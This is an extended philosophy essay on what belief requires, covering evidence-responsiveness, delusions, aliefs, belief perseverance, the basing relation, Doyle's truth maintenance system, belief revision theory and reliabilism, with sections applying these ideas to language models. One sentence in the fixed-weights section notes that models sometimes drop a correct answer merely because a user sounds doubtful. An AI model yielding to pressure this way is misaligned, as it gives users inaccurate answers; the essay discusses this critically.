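Flores agrees with Helton that belief requires a capacity to respond to evidence, but argues for this from what people use the concept of belief for. One use is to mark the attitudes that people can address by offering evidence, as opposed to bullying or appealing to emotion. If a driver tells the inspector that the neighbour believes the bridge will hold, this suggests that the inspector could usefully show the neighbour the report. The neighbour may not listen, since many ordinary beliefs are hard to shift.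 But the driver's remark suggests more than that he might change his mind by accident, and Flores concludes that it implies a capacity to respond rationally.

Something can have a capacity or disposition that doesn't show. A glass packed in foam is still fragile, even though it won't break when dropped, and philosophers say that the foam masks its fragility. Flores thinks that distraction, social pressure or a wish to keep a belief can mask the capacity to respond to evidence in the same way.

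The capacity to respond to evidence doesn't require language or reflection. Bees appear to update an internal map of their surroundings when another bee's dance tells them where to find pollen, and Flores thinks this is probably enough. Caterpillars find food by climbing towards the light. If someone puts a lamp at the foot of the tree, the caterpillars climb down and starve, because their behaviour comes from a fixed mechanism that new information can't correct.

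An obvious objection is that people use the concept of belief mainly to predict what others will do. Flores replies that desires also help with prediction, so the objector has to say what is special about the way beliefs do. Dispositionalists can answer that believing something means being ready to act and reason as though it were true. Flores also grants that the argument might show only that responding to evidence belongs to the prototype of belief, which would allow atypical beliefs like Sheryl's. The argument supports this weaker conclusion better, since a concept can serve a purpose even if a few of the things it covers don't.

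### Delusions

Delusions are the best-known real-life challenge to attitude dependence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a woman with the Capgras delusion may say that an impostor has replaced her father. Because her body no longer responds automatically to familiar faces, the man looks exactly like her father but his face feels strange. Some people seem to have the same damage without developing the delusion, so two-factor theorists think that patients must also have trouble assessing the idea of an impostor or giving it up later.

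Delusions seem not to respond to evidence. Some philosophers think beliefs must respond to evidence, so they conclude that delusions are something else, such as imaginings. Lisa Bortolotti and others hold that delusions are beliefs and conclude that beliefs need not respond to evidence.

Patients' behavior gives some support to each side of the dispute over whether delusions are beliefs. Flores (2021), in *Delusional Evidence-Responsiveness*, cites a review of 260 people with the Capgras delusion, 18% of whom attacked the supposed impostor. That is hard to explain if they were only imagining an impostor. But the encyclopedia also describes a man who says that an impostor has replaced his wife, yet shows no concern for her and never looks for her. Noordhof, in *Delusion and Nondoxasticism*, surveys the theories on which delusions are not beliefs and concludes that none has succeeded so far.

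Flores rejects the assumption that the two sides share, and argues that patients have the capacity to respond to evidence but other factors mask it. The most direct support comes from patients who changed their minds. A woman known as LU claimed to be dead. An examiner asked how she had known that her grandmother was dead, and LU answered that her grandmother's eyes were closed and her grandmother wasn't moving. LU admitted that she herself was moving and talking, and she became less certain. Within a week the delusion seemed to have gone. A man recovering from the Capgras delusion reasoned that his wife, Mary, could not have vanished from the room, and that the woman with him knew about things from 40 years earlier. He concluded that she had been Mary all along.

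Even patients who keep their delusions often treat evidence as relevant. One woman who said she was dead agreed that her doctors would not feel their hearts beat if they were dead, but insisted that she was an exception. Other patients avoid evidence against their delusions, and avoiding it would be pointless if it could not affect them.

The recoveries are strong evidence about particular patients, though they don't always show what caused the change. LU's delusion, for example, might have been fading already. A defender of attitude dependence might also blame every failure to respond on some mask, and then no finding could count against the view. Flores reduces this danger by naming the masks, which include strange experiences, a wish to keep the delusion and cognitive biases. Researchers can then check what happens without them, and patients who get better at overriding their biases find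 it easier to give up their delusions. If brain damage had destroyed, rather than masked, a patient's ability to assess the idea of an impostor, that patient would be a real-life Sheryl. Flores claims only that all or the vast majority of delusions respond to evidence in the relevant sense, and acknowledges that different delusions may involve different mechanisms.

### Aliefs and religious credence

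Tamar Gendler introduced the term "alief" in 2008 to explain why people sometimes react in ways that conflict with their beliefs. Visitors to a glass walkway over the Grand Canyon may tremble even though they are sure that it will hold them. On Gendler's account, they tremble because of an alief, an automatic, associative state that combines a representation, a feeling and an urge to act, roughly "long way down, frightening, get back". Reading the safety certificate doesn't stop the trembling. She concludes that an alief isn't a belief, because beliefs change in response to evidence and aliefs don't. The engineer might likewise grip the rail in the middle of the old bridge without doubting her figures.

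Gendler also uses aliefs to explain prejudices that people sincerely disown. Eric Mandelbaum replies that these prejudices are beliefs, because arguments can change some of them in ways they could not change mere associations. He and Gendler apply a similar test but disagree about whether these prejudices pass it. Flores points out that an association usually takes repeated experiences to build up or wear away, whereas a single piece of evidence can end a belief. The trembling probably fails this test, but some prejudices may pass it.

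Neil Van Leeuwen divides what people call beliefs into two kinds of state. Factual beliefs, such as the belief that there is beer in the fridge, respond to evidence and guide action and inference whenever they are relevant. Religious credences, on his account, don't respond to evidence the way factual beliefs do, and they guide behaviour mainly in religious settings. They signal loyalty to a group and provide a view of how to live.

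Van Leeuwen draws some of his support from the way people talk. In studies he published with Larisa Heiphetz and Casey Landers in 2021, Americans completing sentences about other people's views tended to choose "believes" for religious claims and "thinks" for matters of fact. He and other colleagues found a similar pattern for the corresponding words in Ghana, Thailand, China and Vanuatu.

The pattern shows that people draw a distinction, but it may not be between two kinds of state. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that "I believe that" can express either faith-like conviction or uncertainty, so a speaker might choose it to show how confident someone is. Flores takes the findings to mean that the ordinary word "belief" differs from the philosophers' term, which covers cases like believing there is beer in the fridge. Neil Levy argues that religious convictions are ordinary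 factual beliefs, as do Maarten Boudry and Jerry Coyne. Their view gains support from cases in which people refused medical treatment because they expected God to heal them, since those refusals are hard to describe as gestures of loyalty confined to church.

Others accept that religious and political convictions resist evidence but say that the capacity to respond to it is masked. If giving up a conviction would threaten someone's sense of who they are, they may resist evidence that they would accept on another subject. *How Beliefs Persist Amid Controversy*, a 2025 article, lists further reasons why people keep views that they know millions reject. They may think that their opponents are ignorant or biased, or that nobody can settle the question. Neither reason suggests that they are unable to revise the view. Some people lose their faith after studying the history of a sacred text, and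 it would be odd to say that they had no belief until they responded to the evidence.

### Beliefs that outlast their evidence

Some well-known experiments seem to show that ordinary beliefs don't respond to evidence either. In 1975, Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard asked students to tell real suicide notes from fake ones. They told some students that they had identified 24 out of 25 correctly, and others only 10. The scores had nothing to do with the students' answers, and the researchers later told them so. Even then, the students given high scores rated their ability higher than those given low scores did. According to a short retelling in *Belief Perseverance & Motivated Reasoning*, those told they got 24 right continued to rate themselves above average.

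In a second experiment, other students watched the whole procedure, including when the researchers revealed that the scores were false. The observers' impressions of the student they had watched also persisted, so a wish to think well of oneself can't be the full explanation. A longer debriefing, in which the researchers described how false impressions can survive in this way, generally removed the students' mistaken views of their own ability.

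In 1980, Craig Anderson, Lepper and Ross studied a more general belief by giving people two case histories of firefighters. Some people read that the risk-taking firefighter did well and the cautious one did badly, and others read the reverse. The researchers then revealed that they had made up both cases. People still tended to believe in the relationship between risk-taking and success that their cases had suggested. The effect was stronger among people who had written an explanation for that relationship.

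In 2007, Cathy McFarland, Adeline Cheam and Roger Buehler repeated the false-feedback procedure with a different test and again found that impressions persisted after a standard debriefing. The effect disappeared when they told people that the test was fake as well as the score. This makes the original result look less like a refusal to respond to evidence, because someone who learns only that her score was false may still think that the test measured a real ability, and may remember feeling confident as she worked through it.

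The explanations that people wrote in the firefighter study could play a similar part. Suppose someone reasons that firefighters have to make quick decisions in danger, and that people who like risk are better at this. That argument may be weak, but it doesn't depend on the two case histories, so it survives when they turn out to be fictional. The person has kept her belief on a new ground. (Gilbert Harman used the perseverance findings to argue about whether people keep track of their reasons at all.)

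Withdrawing evidence for a claim is also different from giving evidence against it. A student who learns that her score of 24 was invented has no evidence that she is bad at the task. She should return roughly to her earlier opinion, and the students were irrational not to. But Helton's first premise concerns people who have strong evidence that what they believe is false, and these experiments didn't give the students any such evidence.

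Above all, the experiments measured how people actually responded to evidence, while Helton's and Flores's versions of attitude dependence concern the capacity to respond. The longer debriefing is direct evidence that the students had this capacity, since it changed their minds within a single session. Anderson later found that asking people to explain how the opposite relationship might hold reduced the firefighter effect, and Helton cites research in which people moderated their views when encouraged to consider opposing evidence. To show that the capacity was missing, researchers would need to find a view that didn't change under any of these conditions. The findings are much more damaging to the claim that people are strongly inclined to follow the evidence.

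### A capacity to revise in a system with fixed weights

The language model affirms the sentence about the bridge because training left a trace in its weights. Suppose a user pastes in an inspector's report of deep cracks in the supports, and the model answers that the bridge is unsafe. In a new conversation without the report, it again answers that the bridge will hold, because its weights haven't changed.

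If the belief is the trace in the weights, the model can't revise it in ordinary use. Developers could change it by further training, but that wouldn't satisfy Helton's condition, which requires the believer to do the revising with mechanisms and skills it already has. A model that could gain this ability through retraining doesn't yet have it, just as a person who could learn to read Mandarin by taking a course can't yet read it.

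If the belief is instead a state that the model is in during a conversation, produced by the weights and the text together, then the model may well be able to revise it. Neither Helton nor Flores requires a revision to be permanent, so the model's return to its old answer doesn't by itself show that it lacks the capacity. Suppose a man with severe amnesia remembers the bridge from his youth but can't form new memories. When his daughter shows him the cracks, he agrees that the bridge is unsafe, and an hour later he tells a visitor that it will hold. We would naturally say that he changed his mind and then forgot why.

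The change must be a response to evidence, and a different answer alone doesn't show that it is. Models sometimes drop a correct answer just because a user sounds doubtful, which is closer to giving in to pressure. A model with the capacity to revise should change its answer more for an inspector's report than for an anonymous rumour, and not at all for a report on some other bridge. It should do so across many wordings of the same evidence, since Helton doesn't count a fluke success as an ability. It should also distinguish evidence from supposition. If a user asks what would happen if the supports were cracked, the model should be able to work out the consequences and still say that, as far as it knows, the actual bridge will hold.

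A model's failure to respond to evidence would need to be interpreted as carefully as a person's. Suppose a developer instructs the model never to contradict the council's published load limits, and it repeats the limit despite the inspector's report. If it would respond to the report without those instructions, they may be masking its capacity to respond to evidence. If it repeats the limit whatever its instructions and however strong the evidence, its state is like Sheryl's view about the market, and whether to call it a belief depends on whether Helton is right about her.

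## Whether a belief changes when its grounds change

Someone who responds well to evidence may give up a bad reason for a belief and keep the belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person who reasons that Pablo Neruda must have been a great poet because he was a revolutionary and all great poets are revolutionaries. She later realises that this inference is invalid, since revolutionaries can write badly. By then she also thinks that everyone who has won the Nobel Prize in Literature is a great poet, and that Neruda won it. Her grounds have changed completely, but she never stopped believing that Neruda was a great poet.

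Basis dependence is the view that a token belief's identity depends on its grounds. If it depends on the belief's current grounds, then Neruda's admirer lost one belief and gained another with the same content, without noticing. To assess that, we need to know what makes something a ground of a belief.

### Holding a belief for a reason

Ye's *A Doxastic-Causal Theory of Epistemic Basing* describes two students who have done exceptionally well in an epistemology course and so have strong evidence that they will get an A. Anna bases her belief that she will get an A on this evidence, while Barry bases his on his hope that he will. Anna's belief seems better than Barry's, although her evidence is no stronger. The two beliefs differ in the basing relation, which is the relation between a belief and its grounds.

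On causal accounts, Anna's results are her ground because they cause her belief. Some causal theorists require only that a reason produced the belief, while others require that it sustain the belief now. Both must explain why some causes are not grounds. Plantinga's tea drinker, for example, scalded his leg because he saw Sylvia, and so believed that his leg hurt, but seeing her was not a ground for that belief. Kevin McCain counts only direct causes as grounds. The pain comes between seeing Sylvia and the belief, so only the pain is a ground. But the same rule excludes the early steps of an argument. If the engineer infers the strength of the beams from the thickness of the steel, and infers from their strength that the bridge will hold, the thickness of the steel is not a ground for her belief about the bridge. McCain accepts this and says that the belief merely depends on the earlier step.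 John Turri instead requires the causal link to show one of the person's cognitive traits, such as a habit of trusting her senses or of drawing a certain kind of inference.

Doxastic accounts appeal to what the person thinks of the reason. On the simplest version, a reason is a ground for her belief if she considers it a good one, whatever caused the belief. That seems too broad. Ezekiel believes everything his cult leader tells him, including that his own belief in God is a good reason for everything else he believes. But his belief that it is raining surely doesn't become based on his belief in God.

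Considering a reason good may still be necessary. Leite, in *Believing One's Reasons Are Good*, imagines a man who says that his lawn has moles because it is full of holes and hillocks, and then says he has no view on whether these are good reasons. It is hard to understand him as giving his reasons at all. Critics worry about a regress. If the man must believe that the holes support his conclusion, perhaps he must also believe that the holes and this belief together support it, and so on. Leite replies that the belief about support is not an extra premise, so nothing more is needed to connect it with the conclusion. A harder problem is that small children seem to believe things for reasons before they have any concept of evidence. Leite answers that adults can have a kind of justification that small children can't, but this leaves open what to say about the grounds of the children's beliefs.

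The accounts disagree about a case that Keith Lehrer published in 1971. The evidence shows that a lawyer's client committed seven murders, and everyone assumes he committed an eighth. The lawyer has absolute faith in fortune-telling cards, and he believes his client is innocent of the eighth murder because he reads it in them. He then finds a complicated argument that establishes the client's innocence of that murder. He sees that the argument is good, but the murders are so horrible that he badly wants to believe one man committed them all. Only his faith in the cards is strong enough to overcome that wish. Lehrer thinks the argument gives the lawyer knowledge, so the belief must rest on the argument even though the argument doesn't cause it. Alvin Goldman finds this unconvincing, since the lawyer holds the belief only because of the cards.

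Marshall Swain proposed a compromise in which a belief's grounds include both its actual cause and any reason that would have caused it if the actual cause had been missing and the person had still held the belief. Joseph Tolliver objected with the example of a student who measures a pendulum's length and uses it to calculate the period. If she had held both beliefs without measuring, her belief about the period would have caused her belief about the length. Swain's test therefore wrongly counts her belief about the period as a ground for her belief about the length.

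Suppose the lawyer's horror fades, and he comes to believe in his client's innocence because of the argument. On a causal account, he has acquired a new ground, so basis dependence may imply that he has a new belief. On a doxastic account, the argument was already among his grounds once he recognised that it was good. Two philosophers could therefore accept basis dependence and still disagree about how many beliefs he has had.

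Leite's view that people often make a reason theirs by committing themselves to it raises a further difficulty for basis dependence. Gilbert Harman held that a person's reasons are the considerations that explain why she believes something, whether or not she is aware of them. Leite objects that when people consider why they believe something, they usually think about the subject and not about their own past. He thinks that in many cases there was no earlier fact about which grounds were theirs. If he is right, basis dependence has the odd implication that, in these cases, there was no fact about which token belief the person had until her answer settled it. It is easier to say that she already had the belief and then took a stand on why she held it.

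### Forgotten, replaced and duplicate grounds

A woman once read in a newspaper that the old bridge will hold ten tonnes. She still believes it but has forgotten the article. The article is still her ground if a ground only has to have produced the belief, but not if it has to sustain the belief. She may have since acquired another ground, such as the thought that she feels sure about the bridge and that such feelings have usually proved right. But many people who believe that tigers are native to Asia have never had such a thought about that belief, and they still seem justified in holding it.

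Basis dependence can tie a belief's identity to either its current grounds or its original ones. If current grounds matter, the woman's belief ended when she forgot the article, and another belief replaced it, with different grounds or none. Since people forget gradually and without noticing, neither she nor anyone else could say when this happened. If original grounds matter, she has had the same belief all along, because forgetting the article doesn't change how she formed the belief.

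Tying identity to origins also describes Neruda's admirer naturally. Her belief began with the argument about revolutionaries, and it is still the same belief when the Nobel Prize supports it. But this loses much of the appeal of basis dependence. The engineer's belief seemed different from one that rests on an uncle's word because it has a different kind of support. If only origins matter, a belief that began as a superstition is still grouped with superstitions even when it now rests on careful calculation.

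Jonathan Schaffer's story of a debasing demon is a problem for the version about current grounds. The demon leaves a person's beliefs true and her reasons good, but makes each belief rest on a different reason, which doesn't justify it. Schaffer uses the story to argue for scepticism, since it is hard to rule out that this has happened. If a belief's identity depends on its current grounds, the demon can't move her existing beliefs to bad grounds. It has to destroy them and create others with the same contents, which nothing in the story seems to require.

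A person can also have two grounds for a belief, each sufficient on its own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to a table with a leg at each corner and a fifth in the middle, which would stand on either the four corner legs or the middle one alone. Suppose the engineer has calculated the loads and has also heard from a trustworthy inspector that the bridge will hold. She then learns that the inspector looked at a different bridge, but she still believes this one will hold. If her belief's identity depends on all its current grounds, she has lost one belief and acquired another. If each ground comes with its own belief, she had two beliefs and has lost one. It is simpler to say that she has the same belief with one fewer ground, just as a table is still the same table after someone removes the middle leg.

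Duplicate grounds are also awkward for the dispositional account that Bondy (2017) describes in *Epistemic basing relation*. Roughly, a belief rests on a reason if the person is disposed to revise or give up the belief if they lose that reason. The engineer would keep her belief if she lost either ground alone, so unless she would at least become less confident, the account implies that her belief rests on neither.

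These cases don't refute basis dependence because, as David pointed out, people hardly ever talk about token beliefs and so have no firm habits of counting them. But a defender of the view needs a reason to count beliefs by their grounds, and the cases don't provide one.

### Whether people keep track of their reasons

Harman argued in 1986 that people mostly don't record which of their beliefs justify which, so they can't tell when new information undermines the basis of an old belief. His argument, as Doyle (1992) sets it out in *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision*, is that people rarely remember why they came to believe something and, in experiments, often keep a belief after researchers have discredited the evidence for it.

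Harman argued against foundations theories of belief revision. On a foundations theory, a rational person holds a belief if and only if she has a satisfactory reason for it. Some beliefs are basic, and every other belief needs a non-circular argument from basic beliefs. When the last such argument fails, she should give the belief up. On a coherence theory, it doesn't matter how she came by a belief. She should keep it as long as it fits with her other beliefs, and change as little as possible when she has to revise them. Since people have forgotten most of their reasons, a foundations theory seems to imply that they should give up most of what they believe. Harman found that absurd. He held that a person is justified in continuing to accept something unless she has a special reason not to.

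Doyle replies that a foundations theory can accommodate this by treating the lack of any challenge to a belief as a reason to keep it. He also points out that a mind could record its reasons without always using them or being able to report them, so the experiments don't establish that people have no such records.

*Rethinking the debriefing paradigm* (2012) argues that the people in these experiments are irrational even by a coherence theorist's standards. Harman's own theory requires a person to give up a belief when she comes to think her reasons for it were no good, which he calls positive undermining. This seems the right way to distinguish the experiments from ordinary forgetting. Unlike the woman who forgot the newspaper article, someone who hears that a researcher made up her test score has learned that her evidence was worthless.

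If Harman is right and a stored belief carries no record of its grounds, the grounds can't be part of the belief. Its history could still make them essential to its identity, just as a burn is a sunburn only if the sun caused it. But two people who reached the same opinion on different grounds, and retain no trace of those grounds, may think and act alike. A psychologist would then have little use for a theory on which their beliefs differ.

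### A program that records its reasons

Doyle's program, which he described in 1979, keeps a record of inferences that Harman thinks people do not keep. Computer scientists often call it a truth maintenance system. It works alongside a program that does the reasoning, and it records what that program has inferred from what. Each piece of information has a node, which is *in* if the system currently accepts the information and *out* if it doesn't. A true claim's node can be out because the system has no reason to accept the claim.

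Reasons connect the nodes. Leaving aside some complications, each reason has the form (I, O, c), where I and O are lists of nodes and c is a node. If every node on list I is in and every node on list O is out, then c is in. If both lists are empty, c is a premise. If O has any nodes on it, the reason lets the system adopt c as an assumption, which holds as long as no node on O comes in. Every node that is in also needs a noncircular argument behind it, so two nodes can't keep each other in.

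Suppose the engineer uses such a system, with these nodes:

- D: the drawings give the steel as 12 mm thick
- X: the drawings are out of date
- S: the steel is 12 mm thick
- H: the bridge will hold ten tonnes
- T: the bridge passed a ten-tonne load test

She starts with the three reasons ({}, {}, D), ({D}, {X}, S) and ({S}, {}, H). So D is a premise, the system assumes S because of D unless X comes in, and H follows from S. Then a colleague tells her the drawings are out of date, and she adds ({}, {}, X). Finally, the bridge passes a load test, and she adds ({}, {}, T) and ({T}, {}, H).

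| Node | At first | After the news about the drawings | After the load test |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | in | in | in |
| X | out | in | in |
| S | in | out | out |
| H | in | out | in |
| T | out | out | in |

The news about the drawings defeats the reason for S, and without S there is no reason for H. The load test brings H back but not S. If the load test had come before the news, H would have stayed in throughout. Suppose the engineer had also added ({H}, {}, S) at the start, because she thought only a bridge with thick steel could hold ten tonnes. The news would still take out both S and H, because each would then have only the other to support it.

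To withdraw a claim, the system removes every reason for its node and works out which other nodes still have support. A separate procedure handles contradictions. The reasoning program has to specify which nodes represent contradictions, because the system has no information about what its nodes mean. When such a node gains support, the procedure traces the argument for it back to the underlying assumptions and defeats one of them. If the argument involves no assumptions, the contradiction keeps its support.

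Peter Gärdenfors, a coherence theorist, objected that keeping track of the sources of beliefs takes far more effort than it is worth, since people seldom have to withdraw a justification. Doyle answers that Gärdenfors never works out how much effort it takes. If no reason has anything in its second list, the time for an update grows at worst with the cube of the number of beliefs involved, but otherwise it can grow exponentially.

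The system follows a foundations theory closely, but it does not distinguish claims by their grounds. H is a single node whether the drawings support it, the load test does, or nothing does. This allows the system to keep H when one of its supports fails. A node represents a claim rather than anyone's token belief, so the example doesn't disprove basis dependence. But it shows that grounds can determine whether a belief is kept without being part of its identity.

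### Two ways of holding the same beliefs

Other formal theories represent what a person accepts but not her reasons. In the dominant one, which Carlos Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and David Makinson published in 1985, a person's belief set contains everything that follows logically from it. Someone who believes that Shakespeare wrote *Hamlet* therefore also counts as believing that either Shakespeare or Dickens wrote it. Isaac Levi suggests that a belief set really contains what the person is committed to believing. A belief base, by contrast, contains only the beliefs she holds independently.

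Different bases can generate the same belief set. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) gives an example, slightly simplified here, in which p is the claim that the Liberal Party will support a subsidy for the steel industry, and q is the claim that Ms Smith, a Liberal MP, will vote for it. Abe's base is {p, q}. Bob's is {p, p→q}, where p→q means only that either p is false or q is true. Bob can infer q from his two beliefs, and Abe can infer p→q from q. Each can therefore infer everything in the other's base, so their belief sets are identical.

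Now both men learn that their source for p was unreliable, and they withdraw p without concluding that it is false. The rule is to keep as much of the base as possible, provided that what remains does not imply p.

- Abe is left with {q}, so he still believes that Ms Smith will vote for the subsidy.
- Bob is left with {p→q}. This is true if p and q are both false, so q no longer follows, and he has no opinion about her vote.

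In the encyclopedia's version, Bob's base is {p, p↔q}, where p↔q means that p and q are either both true or both false. The two men then learn that p is false. Abe ends up with {¬p, q} and Bob with {¬p, p↔q}, which implies ¬q. Although they began with the same belief set and accepted the same new information, they now disagree about Ms Smith.

Closed belief sets can also bring back beliefs that have lost their grounds. Someone reads in a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then finds out that the book is a novel and stops believing that Cleopatra had any children. Later, a reliable source tells her that Cleopatra did have a child. Under the 1985 theory's recovery postulate, restoring a withdrawn claim also restores everything that was lost with it, so she would have to believe in the son and the daughter again. Her belief set still contains "if Cleopatra had a child, she had a son",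 even though the novel was her only evidence for it. If her base contained just the two beliefs about the son and the daughter, withdrawing them would leave nothing to bring them back.

Defenders of belief sets can describe Abe and Bob by adding an order of priority among claims, which Gärdenfors calls epistemic entrenchment. In his example, someone believes that it is raining and that Oscar is wearing his hat. Believing that it is raining is equivalent to believing both (a) that either it is raining or Oscar is wearing his hat, and (b) that either it is raining or he isn't wearing it. To stop believing that it is raining, she has to give up (a) or (b). If she gives up (a), she must also give up her belief about the hat, because it implies (a). If she gives up only (b), she can keep it. So if she ranks (b) above (a), she gives up (a) and her belief about the hat, which means she treats the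 rain as the only reason for Oscar to wear it.

A ranking can thus carry information about reasons. But Doyle notes that one way of defining reasons from the ranking allows three beliefs to be reasons for one another in a circle, which a foundations theory forbids. *On the Relation Between the Coherence and Foundations Theories of Belief Revision* claims to prove that coherence and foundations theories are mathematically equivalent. In *Belief Revision and Epistemology*, Pollock and Gillies argue that a theory of revision can't work unless it takes account of the arguments that support a person's beliefs.

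The encyclopedia describes Abe and Bob's bases as "different ways of holding the same beliefs", which seems right about the beliefs' content. Before the news, each man believes something that is true if and only if Ms Smith votes for the subsidy. Someone who classifies beliefs by their effects could object that withdrawing p threatens only Bob's belief that q. But that difference is in how q is connected with p, and a connection between two beliefs need not be part of either one.

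Their token beliefs are a separate matter. If Bob has never inferred q from p and p→q, he may be committed to q without having a token belief that q. If he has, his token belief that q is based on two others, whereas Abe's isn't based on other beliefs. Basis dependence implies that Bob's token belief could not have existed without being based on other beliefs. We can't use the formal theory to tell whether that is true, because it represents the sentences a person accepts, not her token beliefs.

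The example does not favour foundations theories over coherence theories either. *Providing foundations for coherentism* (1999) argues that coherentists also need to distinguish derived beliefs from the rest, because only coherence among non-derived beliefs matters for justification.

### Reliability and the believer's perspective

Abe and Bob could both explain why they expect Ms Smith to vote for the subsidy. The dispute between internalists and externalists about justification often concerns believers who can't explain why they believe what they do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification*, internalists hold that two thinkers who are internally alike are justified in believing the same things. Externalists deny this. For some internalists, "internal" covers whatever a thinker can find out by reflection,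 and for others it covers her whole mental life.

Goldman's reliabilism, proposed in 1979, is a well-known externalist theory. On this theory, a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, one that produces mostly true beliefs. Seeing something in good light is reliable, unlike wishful thinking. Reasoning and memory start from other beliefs, so they count as reliable if they produce mostly true beliefs from true ones. Goldman adds that a belief isn't justified if the believer had another reliable process available that would have led her to drop it. The theory easily explains why people are justified in believing that tigers are native to Asia even if they have forgotten where they learned it. They learned it from a reliable source, and memory preserved the belief.

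Laurence BonJour objected in 1980 that reliability isn't enough to justify a belief. He imagined Norman, a completely reliable clairvoyant about certain subjects who has no evidence that he or anyone else has such a power. One day Norman's power leads him to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York City, but he has no evidence for this belief. BonJour concluded that the belief is not justified.

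In a similar example from Lehrer, a surgeon has secretly implanted a device in Mr Truetemp's head that measures the temperature and causes accurate thoughts about it. Truetemp correctly thinks that it is 104 degrees, but he has never wondered why such thoughts occur to him. Lehrer denies that Truetemp knows the temperature, because he has no idea that his thoughts about it are accurate.

Other examples favour externalists. Amia Srinivasan describes Nour, a young British woman of Arab descent, who comes away from a friendly dinner convinced that her host is racist against Arabs. She can't identify anything he did that would justify this, but he is racist, and she unconsciously picked up subtle cues. Srinivasan thinks Nour knows that her host is racist and that her belief is justified. Externalists can also say that justification requires something internal as well as reliability. Goldman's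 extra condition might make Norman's belief unjustified, if a little ordinary reasoning would have made him doubt an opinion that had no apparent source.

Another objection is that a belief can be justified even if the process behind it is unreliable. In one thought experiment, a demon gives a woman exactly the same experiences as an ordinary, careful person. She reasons exactly as that person does, but nearly all her beliefs about her surroundings are false. A simple reliabilist theory implies that these beliefs are unjustified. Internalists find that implausible because she has reasoned just as well as the ordinary person. Some externalists reply that she has an excuse for her beliefs but no justification, like someone who hits a man he mistakes for an attacker.

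### Whether reliability could divide beliefs

These arguments take for granted what the believers believe. BonJour asks whether Norman's belief about the President is justified, and he doesn't suggest that it differs from the belief of a reporter who has just seen the President in New York. That assumption fails if grounds individuate beliefs and externalism extends to the grounds themselves:

1. The grounds on which someone holds a belief help make it the belief it is.
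2. The process that produced a belief is one of its grounds, and the reliability of the process is part of what makes it the ground it is.
3. Two people can be internally identical although a process is reliable in one of them and unreliable in the other.
4. So two internally identical people can have different beliefs because their processes differ in reliability.

Since any two people have different token beliefs, the conclusion has to be about kinds of belief. A similar argument applies to one person's token belief. Suppose Norman's clairvoyance sustains his belief about the President, and the power becomes unreliable overnight without his noticing. If a belief's identity depends on its current grounds, he wakes up with a new belief.

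The second premise goes beyond externalism about justification. An externalist can say that the ordinary person and the demon's victim have the same grounds, namely their experiences, but that those experiences justify beliefs only where such experiences are mostly accurate. Reliabilism gives no reason to reject this view, on which reliability affects how good the grounds are, but not which grounds they are.

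Content externalists already accept that Putnam's twins have different beliefs although they are alike inside, so the conclusion is not absurd in itself. But the twins' beliefs are true in different circumstances, whereas Norman and a duplicate with an unreliable power would both believe something that is true if and only if the President is in New York City. The difference is that only Norman's belief came from a reliable process, and we can describe it that way without saying that they believe different things.

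It is also unclear how to classify the process that produced the belief. Norman's could be described as clairvoyance, as clairvoyance about presidents, or as an opinion popping into his head, and these types of process may differ in reliability. Reliabilists already have to choose among such descriptions to decide whether his belief is justified, but it would be strange if the choice also determined which belief he has.

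Externalism about justification is separate from externalism about content, so there are four possible combinations of views. The table compares two people who share everything that internalists about justification count as internal. The same things also go on inside their bodies, which is what "internal" usually means in debates about content.

| | Justification internalism | Justification externalism |
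|---|---|---|
| **Content internalism** | Same contents, equally justified | Same contents, but one person may be better justified |
| **Content externalism** | Contents may differ, but equally justified | Contents and justification may both differ |

An internalist about justification who accepts content externalism can't always say that the same things are justified for both people, because they may believe different things. She can say that both are equally well justified in what they believe. Anyone who accepts the first two premises of the argument would add that, under justification externalism, two people could have different beliefs with the same content.

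The demon's victim shows how the two disputes can interact. If the demon captured her last night, her thoughts are still about ordinary trees and rivers, and most of those thoughts are false. If the demon has deceived her all her life, a content externalist might say her thoughts are about whatever regularly produces her experiences. Many of her thoughts could then be true, and the processes that form them might be reliable after all.

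### A reliable model that cannot trace its answers

Suppose researchers ask a language model for the load limits of a thousand bridges, including the old bridge, and it gets 970 right. The model can't trace its answers to their sources because training left no record of which passages support which answers. If the model has beliefs, reliabilism suggests that its belief about the old bridge is justified, provided the relevant process is answering questions about load limits. The model may be much less reliable on obscure bridges. An internalist who requires accessible reasons would compare the model to Truetemp.

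The comparison would be weaker if a user pasted the researchers' results into the conversation. The model would then have a reason to trust its answers about load limits, as someone might trust her sense of direction after checking it against maps. This reason would be the same for every bridge and would have nothing to do with the old bridge's steel. An internalist would presumably count it as the model's own reason only if the model used it, for instance by answering more cautiously if the results were poor. A haulier who has read the results has good reason to rely on the model whether or not the model uses them.

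The model also differs from Doyle's system. Suppose an inspector withdraws a faulty report that was part of the training text. In Doyle's system, removing the reason for the report's node would also take out the claim about the bridge, unless something else supported it, whereas the model's weights would stay the same. If a user mentions the withdrawal, the model may respond to it as new evidence, but like the woman who forgot the newspaper article, it has no record of whether its answer came from that report.

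Internally identical language models can exist in practice, because developers can run exact copies of the same weights. Suppose one copy answers questions today and another answers them in ten years, when heavier traffic has weakened most of the bridges in the training text. The old bridge has not weakened, and both copies answer that it will hold ten tonnes. Only the earlier copy is reliable about load limits. The argument above implies that the two copies have different beliefs about the old bridge, if they have beliefs at all. It is simpler to say that they have the same belief and that a haulier should rely only on the earlier copy.

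## Belief as a commitment in the practice of giving reasons

A haulier might rely on a language model that is usually right about load limits, much as she relies on the thermometer in her cab. The thermometer is reliable but has no beliefs about the weather. In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), Wilfrid Sellars argued that reliable responses are not enough for knowledge. He wrote that to call someone's state knowledge is to place it in "the logical space of reasons, of justifying and being able to justify what ...". Robert Brandom later built a theory of meaning and belief on this idea. He holds that to believe something is to be committed to it in a practice where people can ask one another for reasons.

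### The parrot and the space of reasons

A strain gauge on the old bridge could make a loudspeaker play "the bridge will hold" whenever the strain stays below a limit. A trainer could teach a parrot to squawk the same words whenever a green light on the gauge comes on. Both the gauge and the parrot might respond more reliably than the engineer. On Sellars's view, neither knows that the bridge will hold, because neither can treat its own responses as evidence. He holds that someone who can report that a tie is green must also know that people who say "this is green" in normal light are usually looking at something green. She can then offer that as a reason to believe her report. So even the simplest observation requires knowing many other things.

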